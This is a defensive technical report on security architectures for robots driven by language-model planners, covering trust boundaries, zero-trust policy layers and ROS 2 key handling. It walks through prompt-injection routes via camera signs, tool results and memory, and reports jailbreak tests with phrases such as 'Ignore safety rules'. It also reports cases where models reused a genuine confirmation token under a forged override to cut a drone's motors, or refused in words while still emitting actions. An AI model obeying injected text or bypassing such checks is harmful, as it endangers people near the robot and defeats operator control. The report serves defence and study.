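# Layered security architectures for robots driven by language models

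## How a language model's output becomes robot motion, and where trust changes

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language and use a planner to work out which movements and sensor readings will carry them out. A planner is a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, that turns a goal and a set of observations into proposed robot actions. With a planner, engineers don't have to program every task in advance, but more things can influence the motors. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional robots mostly work from structured goals, sensor streams and fixed software interfaces, while a planner may also read signs in a camera image, retrieved web pages, stored notes and messages from other machines. An attacker who can write to one of those may be able to influence the robot's movements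 without touching a motor controller. A layered security architecture therefore places separate checks along the path from instruction to motor. The five layers described in this report cover identity, input integrity, tool authority, trust between agents and behaviour over time.

### From instruction to motor

In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) gave the command "Move forward 1 m" to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, through software that connects interchangeable models to ROS 2. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is widely used software through which a robot's programs exchange messages on named topics. For example, a laser scanner's program publishes distances on the topic `/scan`, and any program that needs them listens there. ROS 2 also has services, for a single request and reply, and actions, for longer goals such as navigating to a place.

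ROSClaw first lists the topics, services and actions that the robot currently offers and puts the list into the planner's prompt, along with the robot's speed limits. The planner replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Here the call names the function `ros2_publish`, the topic `/cmd_vel` and a velocity. Nothing has moved yet, because the planner's output is only text in a fixed format. A validator then checks that the call uses a permitted interface and that the requested speeds satisfy

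‖v‖ ≤ 1.0 m/s and |ω| ≤ 1.5 rad/s,

where v is the linear velocity and ω the rate of turn. If the call passes, ROSClaw publishes the message, a driver program on the robot converts the velocity into wheel speeds, and the motor controllers do the rest. If it fails, the planner receives the reason and can propose something else. Either way the next prompt contains fresh observations, so the path is a loop. Liu and colleagues write the general form as

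(u, m, o) → s → h → p → a → r → x,

which runs from the user's task u, memory m and observation o through an estimate of the world s, internal reasoning h, a plan p and an executable action a to the robot's state r and the physical environment x. Some newer models go from images and words almost directly to motor commands and expose none of the middle terms, which leaves fewer places to put a check.

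Each planner turn took one to three seconds in the ROSClaw tests, which is far too slow for balance or reactive obstacle avoidance, so dedicated controllers handle both. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) connects language models to drones whose onboard stabilising loops run at hundreds of hertz and do not depend on the planner or the network. These loops make flight safer but do little for security, because they also stabilise a drone that has been sent to the wrong place.

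ROSClaw passes tool calls through its own plugin, but a growing number of systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which language models find and call tools. An MCP server offers the tools. An MCP client, inside the application that runs the planner, requests a list of them and receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The application translates the list into the format that the model's provider expects. When the planner picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server, which runs it and returns the result. Ramos Silva and Burke stress that the planner itself never uses MCP directly and can only request tool calls. Their server, DroneServer, offers 98 tools, whose descriptions take up about 22,000 tokens of every request. *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026) describes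 an MCP interface in front of an unmodified ROS navigation system. Leaving the robot's software unchanged is convenient, but it also means that the software gains no new internal checks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of the checking to whoever writes the server. Its specification for tool calls, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and recommends that a human be able to deny a call. A schema can check that a speed is a number, but not whether anyone entitled to command the robot wanted that speed. Attackers can also influence the model through the tool list. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the internet, notes that the model reads tool descriptions as trusted context before it fills in the arguments.

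In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project retired the opening handshake and the sessions that followed it, so each request now carries its own version and client details. A server can no longer rely on what it established at the start of a conversation. When a tool returns an identifier for later use, the specification advises authenticated servers to check on every call that the caller is authorised to use it, because having the identifier does not confer any rights.

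### Verifying each request

The central idea of zero trust is to check every call, whatever its origin. Older network security concentrated on the perimeter, so a user or program that got inside could reach a great deal. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards agency NIST, instead assumes that an attacker is already inside. A request gets no extra trust for coming from the internal network. The system decides on each request based on the identity behind it, the resource it concerns and the current circumstances, and it grants the least privilege that the task needs. NIST counts actuators, the parts that move things, among the resources that these decisions can protect.

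A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts of a system with different levels of trust. An enforcement point is where software checks a request against a rule and can stop it. NIST compares the space behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and nobody checks them again. It advises making this space as small as possible, which means moving the enforcement point closer to the resource. In a robot, the resource is the motor, and ROSClaw's validator sits one step before the message that drives it.

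Zero trust came from office networks and needs adapting for robots in at least two ways. First, denying a request can itself cause physical harm, and *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) makes that harm an explicit input to policy. Second, a manipulated planner still has valid credentials, and Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) warns that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Proof that a command came from the real planner over an encrypted link is therefore useful but gives little assurance that the command is legitimate, because the planner may be passing on someone else's instructions.

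### Two boundaries and six crossings

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) identifies where those wishes could enter. It models a single ground robot connected wirelessly to an edge server (a computer near the robot), which consults a language model in a provider's cloud. The edge server holds a user interface, a component that turns camera and sensor data into scene descriptions, a prompt builder, a manager for model traffic, and an orchestrator that converts plans into robot commands. It also stores session memory, a library of skills and the policy text that goes into prompts.

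One trust boundary surrounds the edge server and another surrounds the robot. The operator, the cloud model, an external camera, outside services and the physical environment all lie beyond both. Data or commands cross these boundaries in six places.

| Crossing | What passes | Examples of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and edge server | Tasks in, status reports out | Stolen login; hostile instructions in a task; false status that hides unsafe motion |
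| Edge server and cloud model | Prompts out, plans and tool calls back | Replacement of a plan in transit; a well-formed but unsafe plan |
| External camera and edge server | Video in | Fake video stream; text placed in the camera's view |
| Outside services, reached by the edge server or by the cloud model | Maps, weather and other data | False data; instructions hidden in a reply |
| Edge server and robot, over the wireless link | Commands out, status and sensor data back | Jamming; replay of an old command |
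| Robot and physical environment | Motion out, observations in | Deceptive signs; false GPS signals; phantom obstacles in laser-scanner data |

At each crossing they apply STRIDE, a standard checklist covering spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They sort the threats into three kinds, each with its own public catalogue. Conventional cyber threats, such as credential theft and interception, come from MITRE ATT&CK. Adversarial threats come from MITRE ATLAS and exploit weaknesses in machine perception, for instance with a printed patch that makes a vision model miss a person. Conversational threats work through language and come from the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications. The most important is prompt injection, in which the planner reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came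 from someone entitled to command the robot.

Security teams usually handle these threats separately, but Nagaraja and colleagues found that they occur at the same points where trust changes. On the wireless link, an attacker might alter a command, distort the sensor data coming back, or let the robot's camera capture a hostile sign that then enters the next prompt. Encryption addresses alteration in transit but not the sign. A replayed command poses a different problem. It was genuine when the edge server sent it and became dangerous only because the robot or the people around it have since moved.

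The boundary around the edge server is also open to question. The model assumes that everything inside runs on a shared host under common administration, which makes the whole server a single "implicit trust zone" in NIST's terms. Text that gets past the user interface reaches the prompt builder, the memory and the orchestrator, and crosses no other boundary until it leaves for the cloud or the robot.

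### Three routes to unsafe motion

Nagaraja and colleagues then trace three attack chains from an entry point to the motors. In the shortest, a malicious operator, or someone using an operator's login, types a hostile instruction in an ordinary task. The user interface checks the form of the text but cannot judge its intent. The prompt builder adds the scene description, session memory and policy text, and the cloud model returns a plan that takes the robot into an obstacle or a restricted area. The orchestrator matches each step to a known skill and sends the commands. The attack works only if the instruction gets in, it produces an unsafe plan, and nothing catches the plan before dispatch. A defender needs to break only one of these conditions, and the last is the one that does not depend on how the model behaves.

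The weakness in this chain is that nothing independently checks the plan between the user interface and the robot. Other designs fill part of this gap. ROSClaw and DroneServer both check commands before execution against limits on speed, altitude, location or permitted functions, but neither can detect when a plan within those limits differs from what the operator intended.

In another chain, the attacker puts text or a crafted image where the external camera will see it. The edge server converts the picture into a scene description, the description goes into the prompt, and the model treats the attacker's words as an instruction. The image can therefore change the robot's plan, whereas an attack on a conventional vision system only produces a wrong label. Liu and colleagues divide these attacks into two kinds, and the difference matters for defence. If an attacker distorts pixels, the sensor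 data is false, and a more robust vision model may help. If the camera correctly reads a sign that says "ignore your route", the fault lies in treating the sign's text as a command, which a better camera would not fix.

The remaining chain runs through tool calls made inside the model provider's own systems. If the cloud model calls an outside service while planning, a compromised service can return text saying that site policy has suspended obstacle avoidance in this zone, and the model takes that into account. The edge server receives the finished plan with no record of the call, so the operator has nothing to inspect. Ramos Silva and Burke avoid this by running the loop of requests and tool calls in their own software. They also did this because a client hosted by the provider would have required their server to be reachable from the public internet. That reason has weakened since Anthropic's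 *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a preview of tunnels that connect its models to servers on private networks, but a tunnel does not show the operator what the model fetches from elsewhere.

Any of these attacks can persist after the attacker has gone. If hostile text ends up in the edge server's session memory, the prompt builder will fetch it again in later planning cycles.

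Nagaraja and colleagues analyzed one robot on paper and did not test the attacks on hardware. They left out teams of robots and tampering with the model's training. Their evidence for the three chains is also uneven. For hostile instructions from an operator, they cite RoboPAIR and BadRobot, earlier attacks that produced harmful actions on robots. For images and provider-side tool calls, the published attacks they cite hijacked multimodal models and software applications, so they are inferring that such attacks could also reach a robot's motors. That inference is plausible because little in their design would stop such an attack, but they do not estimate how often these attacks would succeed.

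### The planner as an untrusted adviser

Nagaraja and colleagues call the language model an "untrusted advisor" and never assume that its output is safe, correct or within policy. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence, applies the same stance to authority. The model may propose an action, but only an authenticated principal, a person or service entitled to authorise the robot to act, can set or change the authority under which the robot carries it out. This rule holds even if the model runs locally, has been specially trained or works under a protective system prompt. Running the model on the robot would remove the network between them, but the model would still read signs and messages from strangers, through more channels than a designer can list in advance. Writing the security rules into the prompt does not help much either, because a model compromised by an attacker would be interpreting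 the rules meant to restrain it.

A robot's security shouldn't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, because models vary in how reliably they refuse. Models do refuse many such requests, which leaves fewer bad proposals for the downstream layers to handle. Cardenas and colleagues gave four models of early 2026 the same robot, tools and limits, then ran ten adversarial prompts, including "Ignore safety rules", ten times each. The share of prompts that led to at least one proposal outside the policy was 9% for GPT-5.2, 14% for Claude Opus 4.6, 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% for Llama 4 Maverick. The validator blocked every such proposal. In smaller runs on a humanoid robot, which had more functions to misuse, the shares ranged from 14% to 54%.

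These figures come from one laboratory and are weak evidence about the models in use now. The breaches were also not all large. Among proposals that broke a speed limit, the median excess was between 22% and 57%, and one of the prompts was simply "Go as fast as you can". The contrast between the model and the validator still applies to other models. Changing the model altered the rate of bad proposals almost fivefold, while the validator's rule stayed the same. Rewording the prompt to hide the numerical speed limits from GPT-5.2 raised its rate from 9% to 12%, although enforcement had not changed.

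A model's refusal can also fail to stop the robot from acting. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the finding from BadRobot that a model may decline a command in words and still generate the executable instructions for it. The refusal does not prevent software from running those instructions. In many cases, the command itself gives the model no reason to refuse. "Move forward" is harmless in an open room and dangerous at the edge of a drop, and a planner with an outdated or false picture of the scene cannot tell which situation the robot is in.

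An access control has to work whatever the planner outputs, and one check in DroneServer did not. For critical operations such as cutting the motors, the server returned a one-time token with a statement of the consequences, and the client had to repeat the call with the token. Ramos Silva and Burke then gave the models a prompt with a forged override. The server rejected invented authorisation codes, but the planner could read the genuine token in the server's reply, and some models kept trying, sent that token back and cut the simulated drone's motors. Fixed limits on altitude, speed and location held throughout, and no drone left its permitted zone in 110 simulated attempts to send one out. Ramos Silva and Burke wrote the tests for their own server and say that nobody independent has attacked it.

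Fixed limits miss many errors. For example, a drone that flies to the wrong building at a legal height and speed breaks none of the limits. *AuthGuard-R* addresses this by separating what the planner observes from what a principal has signed. A sign that the planner reads on its route may describe a corridor, but it cannot replace the destination the principal signed. The software that enforces this separation needs its own copy of the mission, stored where the planner cannot change it.

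## The five layers and the boundaries they guard

A robot needs several kinds of check, because a protected copy of the mission does not help when an attacker has stolen the operator's login or when a series of permitted movements leads to a collision. *When Agents Control Robots* (Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of how these checks might fit together. Its Zero Trust Policy Model has five layers, each of which checks a different aspect of a request on its way to the motors. The model is still a design. The three researchers, based at Munster Technological University in Cork, applied it on paper to an existing robot arm system but had not yet built the software to enforce it.

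Ranathunga and colleagues wrote the model for systems in which several planners share a job. Each planner acts as an agent with its own role, memory and tools, and can hand part of its task to another agent. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a principal's task and authority pass. These chains change how much damage an attacker can do, because an agent that can only read documents may pass hostile text to one that moves a robot arm. They therefore judge the danger of an input by the most capable agent it can reach.

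Existing rule systems cover parts of this problem. Policy languages such as XACML, Rego and Cedar let software decide who may use a digital resource, but according to Ranathunga and colleagues, none has terms for moving a machine, the origin of sensor data or a sequence of tool calls. Robot standards cover speed, force and workspace limits, but they mostly assume that predictable control software issues the commands, and they have no rules for how a language model interprets a goal or passes on authority.

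### Five questions about a request

| Layer | Question | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is acting? | Each agent's identity, and a valid line of delegation back to a human principal |
| Input integrity | What enters reasoning? | Operator text, sensor data, retrieved documents, messages from other agents and tool results |
| Tool authority | Can it act? | Whether a tool call is within the agent's scope and limits, how much physical harm it could do, and whether it is safe in combination with other calls |
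| Trust between agents | How was it authorised? | Whether each handover of a task kept or reduced the authority that came with it |
| Behaviour over time | Is it still safe? | Whether an agent's recent activity matches its normal pattern |

The identity and trust layers both deal with delegation. The identity layer checks that every link in the delegation chain is genuine, that nobody has revoked it and that the chain starts with a person. Under the trust layer, an agent can pass on less authority than it received but never more, and trust in one agent does not carry over to the next. The layers overlap because the identity layer also forbids a chain from widening its scope. A planning agent that tried to gain control of the gripper through a helper would therefore break rules in both.

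Ranathunga and colleagues describe the behaviour layer as monitoring activity over a window of time, while the other four layers judge individual requests. An exception is the tool layer, which also checks the sequence of commands that make up a movement before the arm carries them out. The behaviour layer works over longer periods and compares an agent's activity with a behavioural baseline, the pattern that counts as normal for it. If an agent repeatedly moves the arm close to the edge of its workspace, for example, this layer would cut the agent's permissions to a minimum until a person restores them.

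Ranathunga and colleagues arrange the layers from operator input to robot execution and place the trust layer after the tool layer. But in practice, one agent usually hands a task to another before any agent calls a tool, so the trust check has to come first.

### What a policy contains

The five layers contain 25 types of rule, which Ranathunga and colleagues call primitives. A policy has seven parts:

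π = ⟨Subject, Object, Predicate, EP, Effect, Obligation, PITBound⟩.

The subject is the agent or person whose action the policy governs. The object is whatever the action concerns, either digital, such as a memory store, or physical, such as a gripper, a sensor or the workspace. The predicate is a condition that software can evaluate, and EP is the enforcement point where the software evaluates it. The three possible effects are PERMIT, which lets the request through; DENY, which refuses it; and DEFER, which suspends it and asks a human principal. An obligation is something the system must also do, such as write a log entry. PITBound sets the lowest Physical Impact Tier at which a PERMIT becomes a DEFER or a DENY. The tier is a grade from 0 to 4 for how much physical harm a tool call could do at the moment it is made.

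Suppose a policy allows an agent to move a robot arm below a certain speed, with a PITBound of 3. Just before a command reaches the arm, software checks the speed, permits the movement and logs it. If a person then steps close to the arm, the same command may rise to tier 3, in which case the system has to ask someone before continuing.

Obligations address a weakness that Nagaraja and colleagues found at every crossing in their model of a ground robot. None of the robot's components kept tamper-evident logs, so investigators could not trace an accident to an operator's instruction, a plan, a sensor reading or network interference. Ranathunga and colleagues make logging part of the policy but do not explain how to protect the logs from an intruder. They also give no rule for settling conflicts, such as when one policy permits a movement and another defers it. A working system would need one.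 Applying the strictest policy would be cautious, but the robot would stop more often.

Another difficulty is that the tool layer handles permission and physical danger together. A DEFER could mean that the system doubts the agent or that someone is standing near the arm, which call for different responses. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, which is not about language-model robots, recommends calculating and logging such risks separately, because a single trust score hides the reason for a decision. *AuthGuard-R* builds this separation into its design, with an authorisation gate that checks whether an action is within what a principal permitted and a safety gate that checks whether it is physically acceptable in the present situation.

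### Cobot-Claw and its five enforcement points

Ranathunga and colleagues use a real system, Cobot-Claw, to show where the checks would go. An operator types instructions in ordinary language, and four agents turn them into movements of a UR3e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots. The Orchestrator agent receives the instructions and delegates work to the other three. The Vision agent interprets data from a 3D sensor, the Robotic agent controls the arm and its gripper, and the Config agent handles configuration. The agents reach the hardware through MCP tools. They can also retrieve passages from a database about the arm, and can run on a local model or one in a provider's cloud.

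In the paper's notation, a system of this kind is a set of six components:

⟨A, O, E, T, Φ, H⟩.

These are the agents, the objects they affect, the enforcement points, the tools, the active policies and the human principals. Ranathunga and colleagues identify five enforcement points (e1 to e5) for Cobot-Claw.

An instruction such as "put the part in the tray" enters at e1, between the operator's command line and the Orchestrator. Checks here can establish who sent it and whether the text is acceptable. The Orchestrator then assigns the Vision agent to find the part and the Robotic agent to move it. Each handover passes through e2, where software can check both the delegation and the message. Passages from the database, stored memories, saved scenarios and descriptions of the camera view must pass e3, where context is admitted, before an agent uses them.

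When the Robotic agent asks to use an MCP tool, e4 checks whether it is authorized to. The last point, e5, comes immediately before a command reaches the arm's controller. This second check is needed because several approved calls can combine into a dangerous path, and a person can walk into the workspace after the planner has made its request. At e5 the system can consider the combined path and the current workspace, whichever model produced the plan.

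These points are places for checks, but Ranathunga and colleagues have not yet installed their policy software at any of them. The monitoring tool Logfire already records activity there, so a future behaviour layer would have data to work with. The general model lists writing to memory as a separate enforcement point, but none of the five points in Cobot-Claw explicitly covers it. An attacker's text could therefore enter a memory store unchecked, and e3 would have to catch it every time an agent retrieved it.

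### How the layers relate to the six crossings

Nagaraja and colleagues drew their two trust boundaries around machines, whereas the points e1 to e5 follow the steps that turn an instruction into a movement. Some of those steps happen inside a single computer. The table below gives this report's own interpretation of how the two schemes relate, and other placements are possible.

| Layer | Enforcement points in Cobot-Claw | Crossings in the ground-robot model |
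|---|---|---|
| Identity | e1, e2 | Operator and edge server |
| Input integrity | e1, e2, e3, and tool results after e4 | Operator and edge server; external camera and edge server; outside services that the edge server calls; sensor data from the robot; observations of the physical environment |
| Tool authority | e4, e5 | Plans and tool calls from the cloud model; commands to the robot; motion in the physical environment |
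| Trust between agents | e2 | None, because the model contains one robot and no crossing between agents |
| Behaviour over time | Records from e1 to e5 | No crossing of its own |

The match is far from one-to-one, since input integrity is relevant at five of the six crossings and trust between agents has no crossing at all. Two of the enforcement points lie inside what Nagaraja and colleagues treat as one protected area. With checks at e2 and e3, software would examine hostile text again whenever one agent sent it to another or retrieved it from memory. This is an advantage of the policy model over a scheme that guards only the edges of machines.

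The policy model leaves the wireless link between edge server and robot mostly to other controls. Its rules check requests, so they can't help when an attacker jams the link and no request arrives. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a robot without a fail-safe might then continue its last action indefinitely. Preventing this requires an onboard rule that stops the robot safely when it loses contact. The risk from altered commands depends on where e5 runs. If e5 runs on the edge server, an attacker on the wireless link can change a command after its last check. If e5 runs on the robot, it can reject an altered command that breaks a limit, but it may accept a replayed command unless the system also checks that the command is new. The link therefore needs encryption, authentication and replay protection in either case.

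Tool calls inside the model provider's systems are also not covered by the policy model, because they pass through neither e3 nor e4. The remaining protection is to check the finished plan at e4 and e5, unless the operator turns off the provider's tools or runs the model locally. A plausible but wrong destination could still pass those checks.

Few of the checks deal with information leaving the system. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a cloud model reveal the mission details and safety rules in its prompt, or send them elsewhere through a provider-side tool call. Status reports to the operator are also exposed, and they matter particularly because DEFER relies on a person's judgement. If an attacker falsifies a report to show an empty workspace, even a careful operator may approve a dangerous movement.

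### Five classes of attack

Ranathunga and colleagues assume that an attacker can insert content through any input channel, including the operator interface, sensors, retrieved documents, tool results and messages between agents. The attacker cannot change the model's weights, the system's cryptographic material or the hardware's firmware. They describe five classes of attack within those limits.

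In adversarial perception injection, the attacker changes what the sensors detect, for example by moving an object or blocking part of the camera's view. The Vision agent then builds a false picture of the workspace, and other agents plan movements from it. In cross-agent prompt propagation, a hostile instruction passes from agent to agent along the delegation chain until it reaches one that can move the arm. Context poisoning puts false information into a prompt, a memory that lasts between sessions or a document database.

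Tool scope escalation gives an agent more permissions than it was granted. An attacker might manipulate the configuration or get an agent to create a sub-agent with wider authority. Physical actuation sequence abuse is the hardest to detect from any single request because each command complies with the rules, but together the movements cause a collision or take the arm outside its workspace.

Ranathunga and colleagues then give a table of the individual rules that would detect, prevent or contain each class. The same entries appear here by layer.

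| Attack class | Detection | Prevention | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perception injection | Input integrity | Input integrity; tool authority | Tool authority; behaviour over time |
| Cross-agent prompt propagation | Input integrity | Input integrity; trust between agents | Trust between agents |
| Context poisoning | Input integrity | Input integrity | Behaviour over time |
| Tool scope escalation | Identity; tool authority | Identity; trust between agents | Trust between agents; behaviour over time |
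| Physical actuation sequence abuse | Tool authority | Tool authority | Behaviour over time |

No cell is empty, but Ranathunga and colleagues filled the table by reasoning about the design and did not run the attacks against working defences. Their one experiment, with 60 runs on Cobot-Claw, tested whether two models chose suitable arm speeds without policy enforcement. It supports adding a check at e5 but cannot show how well that check would work.

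The defences are also less independent than the table suggests. For four of the five attack classes, Ranathunga and colleagues count the same rule as both detection and prevention. Perception injection and sequence abuse each have only one detecting rule, which is also one of their two preventive rules. If that rule misses an attack, only the other preventive rule is left to stop it.

The rule that should detect perception injection checks the provenance of sensor data, meaning where the data came from. But if an attacker moves a marker on the table, the genuine camera sends an accurate picture of the marker in its new place, and a check of origin alone would accept it. Detecting the deception would require something more, such as a second sensor or a comparison with the known layout. Nagaraja and colleagues describe a related attack in which someone with physical access inserts hardware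 between a robot's camera and its computer. The hardware changes the images before they reach any software, so the data again seems to come from the right device.

The identity layer contributes only one rule to the table, which guards against tool scope escalation. None of the five classes starts with a stolen operator login, although Nagaraja and colleagues list stolen credentials among the threats to the operator interface. Someone using a stolen login could send harmful instructions that meet every formal requirement of the delegation chain. The table covers routes to unsafe motion but leaves out other aims an attacker might have, including data theft and loss of service, both of which Ranathunga and colleagues name.

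The enforcement software and attack tests were still plans in May 2026. The proposed software has one component that collects live information about the workspace and the origin of sensor data, another that evaluates the 25 types of rule, and enforcement points that carry out the decisions. Ranathunga and colleagues then plan to have testers act as attackers in a red-team exercise that covers all five classes on Cobot-Claw. There appears to be no later version of the paper or working implementation.

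### Other ways to divide the system

Huang and colleagues group defences by where they operate in the robot system. Their six layers are perception and data, cognition and planning, control and execution, world model and context, interfaces and integration, and infrastructure. One of their examples, Safety Chip, translates written safety requirements into formal logic and removes from a plan any actions that violate them. They place it in both the planning and execution layers. In the policy model, all of Safety Chip would fall under tool authority, because it controls whether the robot may carry out an action.

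Dividing a system by its parts helps engineers decide where to install a defence. The five questions are better for finding decisions that nobody has assigned to any component. For example, none of Huang and colleagues' six layers specifically covers who gave an order or how authority passed between agents. However, their infrastructure layer includes isolation and trusted execution, which have no layer of their own in the policy model. This is a serious omission because the software that evaluates the policies must run where a compromised agent cannot alter it.

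Huang and colleagues also found that current defences connect poorly across layers. A plan can pass a check against formal rules as a list of symbolic steps, even though the check doesn't account for the arm's continuous motion. Low-level controls can keep that motion within safe bounds, but they do so without information about the plan's purpose. The same problem could arise between e4 and e5 if the check on the tool call and the check on the movement do not share information.

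*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, and cloud, edge and data. It treats the borders between them as logical rather than fixed and does not claim that this division is best for every purpose. All four Cobot-Claw agents would belong to the algorithm and decision layer, so a hostile instruction could travel from the Orchestrator to the Robotic agent without crossing a border. The scheme is more detailed closer to the motors, where it separates the robot's hardware from the drivers and communication software. Most of these lie beyond e5, and the policy model does not cover them.

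The survey by Liu and colleagues also has five layers, but bases them on where an attacker first gets in. One covers the development and supply chain, including training data, model weights and third-party components. Of the survey's 58 attack records, 16 involve this entry point, which Ranathunga and colleagues largely exclude by assuming that the attacker cannot change the model. Of its 61 defence records, 46 involve the interface for actions and tools, four involve communication between agents or robots, two involve context and memory, and two involve middleware, networks and external services. These figures measure research activity, not the likelihood of an attack, so someone building the five layers would find far more published work on tool authority than on trust between agents.

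## Identity: proving who commands which robot

Carrying out a robot's order involves the person who gives it, the software agent that plans the work, the robot that moves, and the program that sends the final message to the motors. Each has its own identity and needs its own credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Systems often combine these identities. For example, an operator might log in on a tablet and start a planner that sends everything under a single key stored on the robot. An investigator could not tell which of the four caused a movement, and a thief who copied the key would have the powers of all four.

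| Identity | Typical credential | If an attacker steals it | If the system does not ask for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human principal | Login or signing key | The attacker can give the robot tasks in that person's name | Anyone who reaches the interface can give orders |
| Software agent | Access token or agent key | The attacker can call tools with that agent's permissions | Any program can pose as the planner |
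| Robot | Device key or certificate | The attacker can pose as the robot and send false status reports | An order for one robot may work on another |
| Program sending a message | Program key and signed permissions | The attacker can publish on every topic open to that program | Any program on the network can publish motor commands |

ROS 2 has had tools for identifying programs for years, whereas the proposals below for signed missions and signed MCP messages date from 2026.

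### How SROS2 identifies a program

Without added security, a program that can reach a robot's ROS 2 network can turn the robot's wheels by publishing a velocity on `/cmd_vel`. SROS2, the set of ROS 2 security tools, adds authentication, encryption and access control by configuring protections in the Data Distribution Service (DDS), the messaging standard that carries ROS 2 traffic.

The owner first creates a keystore, a directory that holds the whole system's keys, certificates and policies. As ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* explains, the tools start by generating a certificate authority, a pair of keys that serves as the root of trust. Every robot carries the public certificate. The private key signs the other credentials, so anyone who obtains it can add programs to the system or change what existing programs may do. The robot does not need the private key to run, so the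 owner can keep it offline.

Next, the owner creates an enclave, a set of security files, for each program. Three of its six files are specific to the program: a private key, a certificate that links the matching public key to the program's name, and a signed list of permissions. The other three apply to the whole system: a certificate for checking identities, another for checking permissions, and a governance file with general rules, such as whether to admit programs that have no credentials. The authority's signature covers the exact text of the permissions, so adding a single space invalidates the file.

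When two programs connect, each checks that the trusted authority signed the other's certificate and permissions. The permissions state which topics a program may publish or read. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), an overview of the software's design, describes how the programs then derive encryption keys from a secret they agreed on during authentication. They use these keys with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, to prevent outsiders from reading or replaying messages.

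Suppose only the program that relays the planner's commands has permission to publish on `/cmd_vel`. A stranger's laptop on the same Wi-Fi network has no valid certificate, so the motor driver ignores it. The robot's own camera program has a certificate but no permission for that topic, so SROS2 blocks it too. But if the planner reads a hostile sign and requests a turn towards a staircase, SROS2 lets the command through, because the relay program has a valid identity and the right permission, and its message is encrypted. The permissions control which topics a program can use but don't limit the speeds or destinations it can command.

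### Weaknesses in configuration and key handling

SROS2 is off by default, even when all the security files are in place. According to the ROS 2 documentation, even after an owner switches it on, a program with faulty files will still start without protection unless the owner also changes a second setting to "Enforce". If every program has the same fault and that setting is unchanged, the robot may appear to work normally with no security at all.

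According to a ROS 2 design document, owners can also choose whether an enclave covers a single process, a user, a robot or a whole swarm. A shared enclave is easier to manage, but its programs share one identity. With one enclave per robot, the camera program has the same key and permissions as the program that drives the wheels, so an attacker who takes over the camera program can also drive the robot.

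In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a formal model of ROS 2 communication and searched it for violations of security requirements. They found four weaknesses in the versions they examined that correct configuration did not prevent. Two let a robot keep permissions after the owner had withdrawn them. SROS2 replaced old permission files without cancelling them, so a hostile robot could save a copy and present it later with its signature still valid. DDS loaded permissions only when a program started, so a robot could keep its old access by refusing to restart. The other two weaknesses exposed information about the network and about other programs' permissions.

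In one simulation, a cleaning robot kept its permissions from earlier jobs and used them to close automatic doors in front of other robots. Deng and colleagues then attacked three physical TurtleBot3 robots by sending false positions to the system that planned their routes. The victim robot crashed into walls and other robots when its local obstacle avoidance was off, and stopped working when it was on because the planned route conflicted with what its sensors detected. These attacks require control of one robot that already has valid credentials, so they don't show that an outsider can gain access.

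The ROS 2 project responded by adding certificate revocation to its development version in July 2022, according to Deng and colleagues' project page, *Secure SROS2* (2022). At the time, Deng and colleagues described this as a documented manual procedure and said that no complete, automatic solution existed. They also found that ROS 2 messages did not identify their publisher and that SROS2 kept no logs. If two programs could publish on the same topic, the receiver could not easily tell which had sent a command.

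An attacker who steals a robot's keys can send it commands that it accepts as legitimate. Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* on a QCar2, a research vehicle driving a route with four stop signs. Without keys, a second vehicle on the same network could not see any of the protected topics. Once it had a copy of the victim's keystore, the other programs accepted it as legitimate. False commands then made the car brake on a clear road or accelerate into a crash, and false detections made it miss a stop sign.

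The keys leaked through an altered software package that copied them as the owner generated them, so moving the certificate authority's private key offline afterwards would have been too late. Sakib and colleagues tested only one vehicle, ran each kind of false message as a separate trial and did not report success rates. Their attacker also started with a machine on the vehicle's private network to receive the keys. The researchers suggest defences including signed packages, checks on where software comes from, and tests in each receiving program for physically implausible messages.

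Package security matters because ROS 2 developers depend on software from many sources. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) examined 4,429 ready-made software images for ROS, with 74.7 million total downloads. About 10% of those downloads came from outside the main verified publishers. It also examined 5,322 code repositories, of which only 76 were marked as official. An altered package could reach a robot through unofficial sources like these, although the figures are not evidence that any of the software is malicious.

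Research on language-model robots has paid little attention to this part of the system. Only six of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected cover middleware, networks and external services. Two defence records cover the same entry point, giving it the lowest ratio of defences to attacks of the 12 in the survey. The survey mostly covers work on robots that use foundation models, so it understates general research on ROS 2 security. It still suggests that few researchers have tested how a planner and a secured robot network behave together.

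### A mission signed for one robot

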